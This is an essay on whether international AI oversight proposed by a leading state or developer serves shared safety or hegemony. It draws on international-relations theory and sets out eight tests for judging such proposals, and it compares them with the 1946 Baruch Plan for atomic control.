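# International AI oversight led by a dominant state or developer: shared safety or hegemony

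## What a leader's proposal for AI oversight is, and why its purpose is disputed

Under international oversight of artificial intelligence, states or companies accept common rules for building and using AI and let someone check that they follow them. Several leading states and companies in the field have proposed bodies to do this, usually with themselves in charge. Supporters see such bodies as protection from dangers that no country can keep out alone, while critics see them as a way for the leading state or company to keep its lead.

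Both readings are hard to dismiss, because the actor best able to build an oversight body also gains most from writing its rules. An inspector of AI laboratories needs people who know how developers train models, computers to test the models on, and a way to penalize refusal. The front-runners have all of these. But limits on dangerous models also fall hardest on those trying to catch up. A government that fears catastrophe could therefore propose the same rules as one that fears competition, and readers could not tell from the text which of them wrote it.

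### The parties and what they might want

A leader is the state or developer that proposes an oversight body and would hold a privileged place in it. The United States was one in 1946, when it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. A joiner is a state or company that the leader asks to accept its proposal, such as the Soviet Union in 1946. An oversight body is an organisation that sets rules for a technology, inspects those who build it, or restricts them. Writers on AI often cite the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

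Hegemony is one actor's lasting ability to set rules for others without having to obey them in the same way. It would be hegemony if American officials could enter any data centre in Asia while no foreign official could enter one in Virginia, even if the dangers the Americans were looking for were real. Shared safety is protection from a common danger on terms that bind the leader too and that those joining could accept without coercion. An example would be a rule requiring all developers, including the leader's own, to show new models to the same inspectors before release.

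A single oversight body could protect everyone from AI-run cyberattacks and also keep its founder dominant for decades. The founder's motive is therefore a poor guide for judging a scheme. It is better to judge the scheme's terms using eight tests, including whether anyone inspects the leader and whether members may leave.

### Why one country's rules do not suffice

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late November 2026. Slightly less capable models already spread freely across borders. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, by 27 July, so that anyone could download and run it. No government can recall copies that people abroad have already downloaded. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the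 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model together. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and weakly protected systems.

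The leader's own models also pose a danger to other countries. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 of the same attack on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3, and the best of them completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. Governments outside the United States therefore rely on safeguards that they neither write nor check, and they have at least as much reason to want oversight of American laboratories as Washington has to want oversight of Chinese ones.

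Steps against such dangers can alarm a rival. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. One state acts to protect itself, another cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI comes close to meeting the second condition, because a model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or intruders exploit them.

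One current example is the debate over pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models so that safeguards can keep up. This could be done by capping a company's compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and should therefore keep that lead "as large as possible" (quoted by Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI). Controls on chip exports can seem a necessary part of caution in Washington, but in Beijing they look like a rival's attempt to deprive Chinese laboratories of chips. The laboratories are adapting. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

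In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better. Qian attributes this more to anxiety about losing a race than to any measurement. If Qian is right, a leader that won't accept binding limits until it feels safe will keep putting them off.

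Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems doing more and more of the research that produces their successors, as when a model that writes software unaided helps build the next model. A rival that expects this process has even more at stake, because it has reason to fear that a lead of months will grow until nobody can close it.

An oversight body could ease the dilemma by letting each side see what the other is doing, but if one side runs it, the other may view it with the same suspicion as any other defensive step.

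### Who is ahead, and by how much

*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, places the United States and China far ahead of all other countries, with the United States in the lead. In Epoch's data, which run to December 2025, every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to fourteen months.

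Rankings have changed quickly since then. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had meanwhile changed its tests in a way that put Chinese models at a slight disadvantage, which may explain part of the fall.

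Chips are distributed more unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts it at 15%, against 75% for the United States. The 11% figure rests on Epoch AI's ownership data, which leaves smuggled chips out of China's total. MUFG also reports that Nvidia, an American company, holds over 80% of the market for AI processors. American control is limited, however, because Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, which in turn depend on Dutch machines. This gives a few of the small states that join some bargaining power.

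Estimates of China's lag in months look precise and depend heavily on method. Companies release models at intervals, so an analyst can compare the laggard with the next American model above it or below it, which stretches or shrinks the gap, or can fit smooth curves to both countries' results. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the curves, and CAISI (2026) used them in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI gave each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each test question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumed that the model answers correctly with probability

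pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI chose the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models. The American line ran about eight months ahead.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI included unpublished tests, on which the model performed more like GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI also committed to its list of tests in advance, which answers the charge that it picked unflattering ones. But it is part of the American government, and no Chinese participant would accept it as neutral.

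Some published estimates of the gap sound far smaller. The 2026 AI Index from Stanford University put the difference in performance at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. Such percentages can coexist with a lag of many months, because strong models score similarly on tests where they are close to the maximum score. CAISI recorded 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a well-known set of science questions, but 78% and 44% on an unpublished programming test.

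Most estimates in months fall between three and nine. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release.

### How much China's progress owes to American work

Copying helps keep the gap small. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one AI model and using its outputs to train another. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

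The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made the most explicit estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up, and ChinaTalk sets out the steps. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Given how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments, that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the lag that Epoch AI observes. The agreement is encouraging but not strong proof, since evidence on distillation is scarce. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain even more than this, because a laboratory that trails by a few months can also buy slightly older training data cheaply and borrow methods that others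 have paid to discover. Methods can spread without theft. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

Much of the progress is nonetheless Chinese. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to the Hindustan Times, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading research on making models efficient. It also reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models because he thought distillation helps a company catch up but rarely lets it overtake.

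In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters for oversight is how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if the leader slowed down. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own industry without an agreement with China. This weakens a leader's claim that it cannot restrain itself until its rival does. However, the better American companies block distillation, the less a later American slowdown would hold China back.

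Anthropic could have both safety and competitive motives for blocking distillation. It says that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic argues that Chinese firms were releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, and the defences may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. Its willingness to lose revenue is evidence for the safety motive. But the defences also hamper its competitors, and in a post on the world of 2028 Anthropic describes a scenario in which America has "successfully defended its compute advantage" through tighter export controls and the disruption of distillation.

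### Four kinds of work, four kinds of leadership

An oversight body may set standards, inspect, restrict, or build AI jointly, and the leader's privilege takes a different form in each.

The leader in standard-setting writes the standards, and its existing practice easily becomes the template. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model and predicts that common standards would save national regulators work and reduce friction between countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for national AI safety institutes to write the standards, because they would work faster than the established international committees, though with some loss of legitimacy. This favours states that already have capable institutes. Standards can also become enforceable, because governments may one day deny powerful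 AI to countries whose rules they judge inadequate.

An inspectorate checks whether developers follow the rules. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed an International AI Organisation to monitor compliance, inside the United Nations or outside it, and other writers have raised the possibility of inspecting large data centres much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. The leader would supply much of the expertise, but might try to keep inspectors out of its own laboratories. An American leader would start with an advantage, because anyone can examine a Chinese model whose weights are public, whereas most leading American models are kept on their makers' servers and can't be fully tested without the makers' consent.

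Restriction means deciding who may build what, and the leader can do this because it controls supply. The United States refused global oversight of AI in September 2026, and it already imposes restrictions on its own authority. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that on 16 November the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. If an international body took over these restrictions, either other countries would vote on American chip policy or the United States would keep control of it under an international name.

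In joint building, members pool money and talent in one project, as European states do for particle physics at CERN. The leader then resembles an owner, since it may host the machines, hold the largest block of votes and decide who uses the results. Joiners stand to gain most from this kind of body because they could use a frontier model that they could never build alone. They would also depend most on the leader, because it could switch that model off.

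## Tests for telling shared safety from dominance

Economists and political scientists who study trade, money and war have argued for half a century about why dominant states build international institutions, why other states follow their lead, and who gains. Philosophers have asked when one state's power over another is acceptable. Theories from both groups suggest which terms of a proposal a prospective member should check before signing.

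### What a leader gains by paying for others

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the Great Depression on the lack of a leader. Britain could no longer afford to lend to countries in crisis and keep its market open to their goods, and the United States could but was unwilling. He saw a stable world economy as a public good. Every country benefits from it, including those that contribute nothing, so each would rather let others provide it. A large enough country may provide it alone, because its own benefit exceeds the cost. The theory that grew out of this idea holds that an open and stable world economy is most likely when a single state dominates. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, call it the most prominent theory among American political scientists for explaining economic relations between the advanced capitalist countries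 since 1945.

Suppose an inspectorate for AI laboratories costs 10 units a year and is worth 12 to the leader and 3 to each of five smaller states. No smaller state would pay for it alone. If the leader pays, it gains a net 2 units, and each smaller state gains 3 without spending anything.

The leader might also charge the others. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one, in which the dominant state makes others contribute. If the leader charges each small state 1 unit, it comes out 7 ahead and they each come out 2 ahead. If it can force them to pay 4 each, it collects 20, spends 10 on the inspectorate and keeps 10, while each of them ends up 1 unit worse off than with no inspectorate. Because the inspectors do the same work in every version, proof that they make the world safer does not rule out exploitation.

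Kindleberger knew of this danger and named both exploitation and public goods in the title of his 1978 essay, *Dominance and leadership in the international economy: exploitation, public goods, and free rides*. The essay appeared in a volume honouring the French economist François Perroux, who had called one country dominant over another when it can ignore the other but the other must take it into account.

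Snidal mainly objected that the theory holds only under narrow conditions. The benefit must be a public good, and the smaller states must be unable to organise without a leader. Protection from a dangerous model is close to a public good, but access to a frontier model is not, because its owner can cut off any user. The second condition may fail too. In the example, the five small states together value the inspectorate at 15 and could pay the 10 themselves if they could agree. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, criticised Snidal's reasoning but built a different model that supports the same conclusion, that cooperation need not vanish when the dominant state declines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects any new world order to come from middle powers, regional institutions, or networks of officials, companies and campaign groups.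 A leader offering safety may then have competitors, which would let joiners hold out for better terms.

### Institutions that outlast the leader or restrain it

International regimes are the shared rules and procedures of a field such as trade. They puzzled realists, who see world politics as a struggle for power and expect little lasting cooperation. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) tried to explain why governments want them. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that institutions provide information and make agreements easier to reach and cheating easier to notice. Members therefore have reason to keep an institution going after the state that built it has weakened, especially since keeping an old one is easier than building a new one.

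If Keohane is right, an AI inspectorate founded by the United States could keep protecting people long after the country lost its lead in AI. But the founder's privileges could survive too. Britain and France still hold the United Nations Security Council vetoes they obtained in 1945, when both ruled empires. The realist John Mearsheimer objected in 1994 that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. On his view, a country that joins should worry less about old privileges than about whether the leader will obey any rule it comes to dislike.

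John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) studies the settlements that followed major wars. The victor can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or accept institutions that limit its own power. Ikenberry argued that the victor can benefit from accepting these limits. It gives up some freedom of action, and in return weaker states accept an order that will still favour it when its strength fades. Weaker states gain some protection against domination and abandonment, and the victor needs less coercion to maintain the order.

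No higher authority can hold the strongest state to the bargain. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation, despite having helped to write the rules. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on a similar problem in the 1950s, when Washington needed others to believe that it would fight for distant allies. As Reiter (2025) recounts in the introduction to *Untied Hands*, Schelling proposed that states tie their own hands so that they could not easily back down. In the case of AI, a president's promise to admit foreign inspectors is a weak commitment. A law that requires laboratories to admit them is stronger, and stronger still if inspectors already have offices inside.

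### Why joining proves little

In Ikenberry's bargain, weaker states accept the leader's order because they gain from it. Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that states may also voluntarily join a scheme that leaves them worse off than they were before it existed, because the leader has removed the option of keeping things as they were.

A state might value its present position at 5. A leader then founds a club whose members sell advanced chips only to one another. Joining is worth 4 to the state, and staying outside is worth 2. The state therefore joins without being threatened, and its government may even thank the leader, but the state is 1 unit worse off than before the club existed.

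The leader can do this only if it gains from going ahead without the other state, an ability Gruber calls "go-it-alone power". Say the leader values the old situation at 6, the club without the other state at 8 and the club with it at 9. It will found the club whatever the other state decides. If the club without that state were worth only 5 to the leader, it would have no reason to proceed after a refusal.

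Gruber applied the argument to European monetary union and to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Mexico joined NAFTA after the United States and Canada had made their own trade agreement, so it had to choose between joining and competing from outside. The founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is an even clearer case. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old trade treaty as the new one took effect, so any country that stayed out would have lost the access to their markets that the old treaty guaranteed.

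Richard Rosecrance's review of Gruber's book, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, praised its insights into why states join when balance-of-power thinking implies they should not, but disagreed with its explanation for the growing number of institutions. AI raises a further difficulty, because the old situation may be disappearing whatever the leader does. If criminals can download a model and use it to attack hospitals, a state's position might fall from 5 to 1 without any club, and joining at 4 would then leave it better off. The test therefore has to establish who or what removed the old situation. There may be more than one cause, since the leader's own laboratories may have helped create the danger.

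A signature therefore shows only that a state preferred joining to being left out. It is weak evidence that the terms are fair, and many signatures are only slightly better evidence if the leader made staying out worse for every signatory.

### When power over others is acceptable

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as a power to interfere in someone's choices that the person affected does not control. His standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives a cruel order. The slave is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind whenever he wished. Interference that the affected person controls is not domination. The sailors who tie Ulysses to the mast, for example, restrain him on his own instructions. On this account, foreign inspectors in a data centre dominate its owner's country only if that country has no share in deciding what they may do.

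Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. The objection is persuasive when people can estimate that likelihood, but those joining an AI oversight scheme would have to estimate it for governments and company boards that do not yet exist. Another difficulty is that strong states have some uncontrolled power over weak ones with or without an oversight body. The body can only reduce that power or add to it, so the fair comparison is with what the leader would do without one.

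Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, similarly judge that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside institutions than from powerful states acting outside them. They ask when an institution has a right to rule, a standard weaker than full justice but stronger than mutual benefit. They reject state consent as a sufficient standard, partly because dictatorships cannot pass on a legitimacy they lack. The consent of democracies is better but still not enough, because a weak democracy may have little real choice. Staying out of the WTO, for example, would hurt it so much that it can hardly choose freely whether to join. They also find global democracy unworkable as a standard, since the world has no shared public or political structure to support it.

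One proposed standard combines several tests. Democracies that respect rights should keep consenting to the institution. It must not persist in violating basic human rights, and it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. It should have integrity, meaning that its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders enough information to check all this and to challenge its aims. Being accountable to someone is not enough. For example, the World Bank has long been accountable to its biggest donors, but that accountability did little for the people affected by its rules.

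Buchanan and Keohane admit that respect for basic rights does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate these institutions and take an unfair share of the benefits. The weight Buchanan and Keohane give to democracies also fits AI awkwardly, because a body could have the consent of every democracy and still leave out China, the only country whose laboratories come close to the American ones.

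### What a concession reveals

A leader seeking domination can describe its plan in the same way as one seeking safety, so a prospective member has to look for acts that a dominance-seeker would avoid. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by giving up something it cannot recover, as when it mobilises troops, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance because voters punish it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats commitment and signalling as two of the main ways institutions might influence states.

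Money already spent on an oversight body can be a misleading sign of sincerity, because a leader bent on dominance might gladly fund an inspectorate that it expects to control. A reassuring signal has to be harder for an insincere proposer to send than for a sincere one. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) builds a model around this condition, in which trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A good concession is large enough to deter a pretender but small enough for a sincere state to survive if the other side cheats. Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support,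 though their participants were not government leaders.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a concession should change a joiner's mind. Suppose a joiner starts out thinking that a proposer is as likely to be sincere as to be seeking dominance. It then asks for a clause that lets foreign inspectors into the proposer's own laboratories. If 80% of sincere proposers and 20% of dominance-seeking ones would accept the clause, then acceptance raises the probability of sincerity to

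(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, or 80%.

A clause affirming that AI should benefit all humanity works differently. Perhaps 90% of sincere proposers would accept it, and 80% of the others. Acceptance then gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53, or about 53%.

Almost everyone accepts the second clause, so the joiner learns almost nothing from its acceptance. Refusal can also be informative, since a proposer that refuses the inspection clause has only a 20% chance of being sincere. These percentages are invented, and real joiners would disagree about them. They would also start with different estimates of the proposer's sincerity. An official in Beijing who initially sees a 10% chance that an American plan is sincere should raise that to only about 31% when Washington accepts the inspection clause.

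The terms of a proposal are a better guide than guesses about its author's motives, which can be hidden or mixed. Governments and companies contain people with different aims, and the same official may want both safety and an advantage. Motives also change with elections and boardroom disputes, while a treaty binds successors until they break it. Most importantly, a participant with no control over the leader's power is exposed to it even if the present leader means well, as Pettit's slave is exposed to the kind master. Terms are public, so rivals who disagree about motives can read the same text. Practice can still differ from the text, so Buchanan and Keohane's demand for integrity applies once a body is running.

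### The eight tests

The eight tests below combine ideas from these writers, none of whom proposed them as a set. Several tests extend an idea beyond how its author used it.

The *equal obligations* test comes from Ikenberry's argument that a leader wins consent by binding itself. A proposal passes if every limit on what joiners may build, own or release applies to the leader's laboratories at the same threshold, or if the text gives a reason and an end date for any exception. Drafters can satisfy the test with rules that are equal only in wording. For example, a ban on training new models above a certain size puts no immediate burden on a leader that finished such a model last month. Equal rules can also be enforced unequally. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s was more lenient with borrowers that had rich and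 powerful patrons.

Equal duties are worth less if one side has to perform them first. The *order of concessions* test, which rests on Fearon and Kydd, is about who gives something up before knowing that the others will. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed to keep its atomic bombs until international controls were working. A proposal passes if the leader first makes a valuable concession that is hard to reverse, or if both sides move in matched stages. Moving in stages need not weaken the signal. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek added costs incurred in instalments to Fearon's two kinds, and found in experiments that high instalment costs also improve credibility. A leader could cheat the test by giving up something obsolete, or by making its last step depend on a condition that it alone certifies.

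The test of *control of decisions* follows directly from Pettit's definition. To pass, a scheme must prevent the leader from making, blocking or reversing decisions by itself, above all decisions about its own conduct. Weighted voting can pass if other members can outvote the leader. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses the problem that equal votes can be unfair when members have unequal stakes. Stakes in AI oversight would be unequal because the United States would have far more laboratories under inspection than Portugal. The easiest way to game this test without changing the votes is to control the budget, the senior staff, the agenda, or the computers on which inspectors test models. Requiring consensus for all decisions also gives the leader what is in effect a veto.

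Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer should assume the worst. *Inspection of the leader* extends their point from the institution to its most powerful member. Inspectors whom the leader did not choose must be able to examine its most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with the same access and notice as anywhere else. The leader may reasonably withhold model weights or trade secrets, since a leak could spread the danger the body exists to contain, but the same limits must protect every member's laboratories. A leader could meet this test on paper while opening only its harmless sites or exempting its best models by declaring them military.

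The test of *freedom to refuse or leave* addresses Gruber's argument. A state that declines to join should keep what it had before, apart from losses that the hazard itself makes unavoidable, and a member should be able to leave after reasonable notice without being punished in unrelated fields. A withdrawal clause alone doesn't guarantee this freedom. The leader can restrict chip exports a year before negotiations begin and then offer to relax the restrictions for members, so that the payoff from staying out has already fallen from 5 to 2 when talks start. This test also conflicts with safety more than the others do, because a body can't protect anyone if its members may leave to build a dangerous model. An arrangement can therefore restrict states that leave and still pass, if the restrictions cover only the dangerous activity and would apply to the leader if it left.

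Snidal's distinction between benevolent and coercive leadership depends on who contributes and who gains, and Buchanan and Keohane make benefit a condition of legitimacy. The test of a *secure share of benefits* is whether joiners receive something that leaves them better off than a realistic alternative would, in a form that the leader can't withdraw alone. A model running on a joiner's own machines is harder for the leader to withdraw than an account on a server the leader controls, but it is also harder to protect from theft. A contract with independent arbitration falls between the two. Leaders usually get around this test with vague wording. A promise of "appropriate access", for example, could mean last year's model at a price the leader sets.

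The test for *decline of privilege over time* draws on Keohane's finding that institutions outlast the power that created them. Early privileges may be defensible when only one member has the expertise to inspect anything. A proposal passes if those privileges shrink on fixed dates or at measurable points, such as when other members supply half the inspectors, and the leader cannot prevent it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that members could periodically reaffirm the founding treaty, but this helps little if refusing again means exclusion at 2. A review conference is an even weaker safeguard when the leader can veto its conclusions. The Security Council's permanent members can each block changes in this way, because amendments to the UN Charter take effect only after all five have ratified them.

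The last test is *fit between restriction and hazard*, which applies Buchanan and Keohane's demands for integrity and public justification to each rule. A rule should restrict what evidence connects to the danger, treat equally dangerous systems alike, and end if the danger does. Limits based on a model's performance in simulated cyberattacks would fit fairly well, while limits based on a developer's nationality would fit badly. In the British and American tests of July 2026, the performance limits would have caught the leading American models before Kimi K3. Limits on compute are harder to judge, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. A leader can exploit this by choosing a technical-sounding measure that catches its rivals, or by calling every form of competition a security threat.

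Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution's claim to legitimacy grows with the number of their criteria it meets and how fully it meets them. The eight tests work in the same way, but a simple total would mislead because the tests depend on one another and differ in how strong they are as evidence. For example, a leader that controls decisions can later vote to suspend inspections or postpone the end of its privileges. The clause on inspecting the leader raises a 50% chance of sincerity to 80% by itself, while eight clauses as undemanding as the one about benefiting humanity would raise it only to about 72%, even if each were independent evidence.

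## The American plans for atomic control, 1945–1946

In August 1945 the United States was the only country that could make atomic bombs. Ten months later it proposed to put the technology under an international authority, but by the end of 1946 the talks were deadlocked. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about AI, because influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Historians still disagree about how serious the final offer was.

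### A monopoly of uncertain length

The value of the American offer depended on how long the country's monopoly would last without an agreement. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, expected in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, usually said twenty. He was relying partly on a secret programme to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the programme controlled 97% of output. Few people could check his reasoning, and President Truman believed him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

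The arsenal was also much smaller than most officials thought. A military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947. Early inspection would have revealed this weakness, so Washington had its own reason to delay it.

In November 1945 Bush drafted a plan in three stages. Countries would first exchange basic science and then admit United Nations inspectors. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had found that the bomb gave him little leverage over Soviet diplomats, and he took a version of the plan to Moscow in December. Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council and Canada.

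### Ownership instead of inspection

Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out an American position. The committee turned to a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer taught the others how atomic energy worked and drafted much of their report, which they finished in March 1946.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a ban on the bomb policed by inspectors. In a passage that HistoryCentral quotes, the consultants saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied on "inspection and similar police-like methods". A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector who finds one still has to work out what its owner intends. If only an international authority may run such plants, the inspector's task is far easier, because any other operator is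 already breaking the rules.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and operate every uranium mine, refinery and dangerous plant in the world, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would do its own research so that its staff knew as much as anyone who might try to cheat. Countries could build power stations and carry out research under its licence. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed, each would have some on its own soil and none would gain a decisive advantage.

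The plan relied heavily on "denaturing", mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel so that it could run a reactor but not explode. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could reverse the process. Groves and several scientists called the idea impractical soon after the report came out, and it never worked as its supporters had hoped.

Under the report's plan, the United States would continue its atomic work until the Authority existed, then hand over information, plants and finally weapons in stages. The consultants gave no date for ending bomb production and did not say whether the UN should destroy the existing bombs or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants were probably vague on purpose, since Americans disagreed about the answer. The consultants also wrote little about punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would depend on openness and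 cooperation, and therefore on good relations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Baruch's speech of June 1946

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and insisted on making policy himself. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, kept the idea of an authority but added new conditions.

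Baruch began with the Authority's powers. It would own or manage all atomic activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and would inspect and license the rest. It alone could study atomic explosives. Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world, and its staff would be international as far as possible. Countries could use research reactors, make medical isotopes and produce some power under licence, with denatured fuel leased from the Authority. Baruch warned that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safeguard. He also wanted the Authority to keep revising the line between dangerous and harmless work as science advanced.

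He then listed five offences that deserved severe penalties: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. He argued that speed mattered because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. The spread of plants, which Oppenheimer's group had seen as insurance, was therefore also a danger.

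Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto punishment. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic offences. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. The United States would have given up its own veto in such cases. Baruch left governments to negotiate the penalties. Zaidi and Dafoe count atomic attack among the possible penalties, although the speech does not mention it.

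The United States would make its concessions last. Once "an adequate system for control" was in "effective operation" and penalties were in place, bomb production would stop, the treaty would determine what happened to existing bombs, and the Authority would receive full information on production. Baruch did not say who would judge whether the system was adequate. During the talks, the United States would disclose only what others needed to understand its proposals. It would reveal more after governments ratified the treaty, then yield control of its plants in stages. All of this was subject to American "constitutional processes", so the Senate could still refuse. Baruch did not mention a right to withdraw.

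### What Baruch changed

The Baruch Plan's largest change to the Acheson–Lilienthal report was its demand that punishment be certain and not subject to a veto. Critics thought this demand pointless. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and even to declare war, whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. A veto would not have prevented a war, but without one a majority could have declared a war lawful, which could matter a great deal to a government that expected to be in the minority.

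Baruch also weakened the Authority's control over mining. The consultants had wanted it to own every mine, but Baruch proposed bringing uranium and thorium under its "dominion" and letting the exact form of control vary with local conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as a transfer of mining and refining to private industry, and they call his version more "pro-business" as well as more hawkish.

His third change concerned the order of events. One of the Authority's first tasks would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Every country would formally have the same duty, but the Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners where its deposits lay while the United States kept its bombs. The United States could then have abandoned the scheme and lost little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace had made the same complaint, comparing the talks to a card game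 in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium deposits and the secret of its scientific progress. In his view, the United States was in effect saying that "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue".

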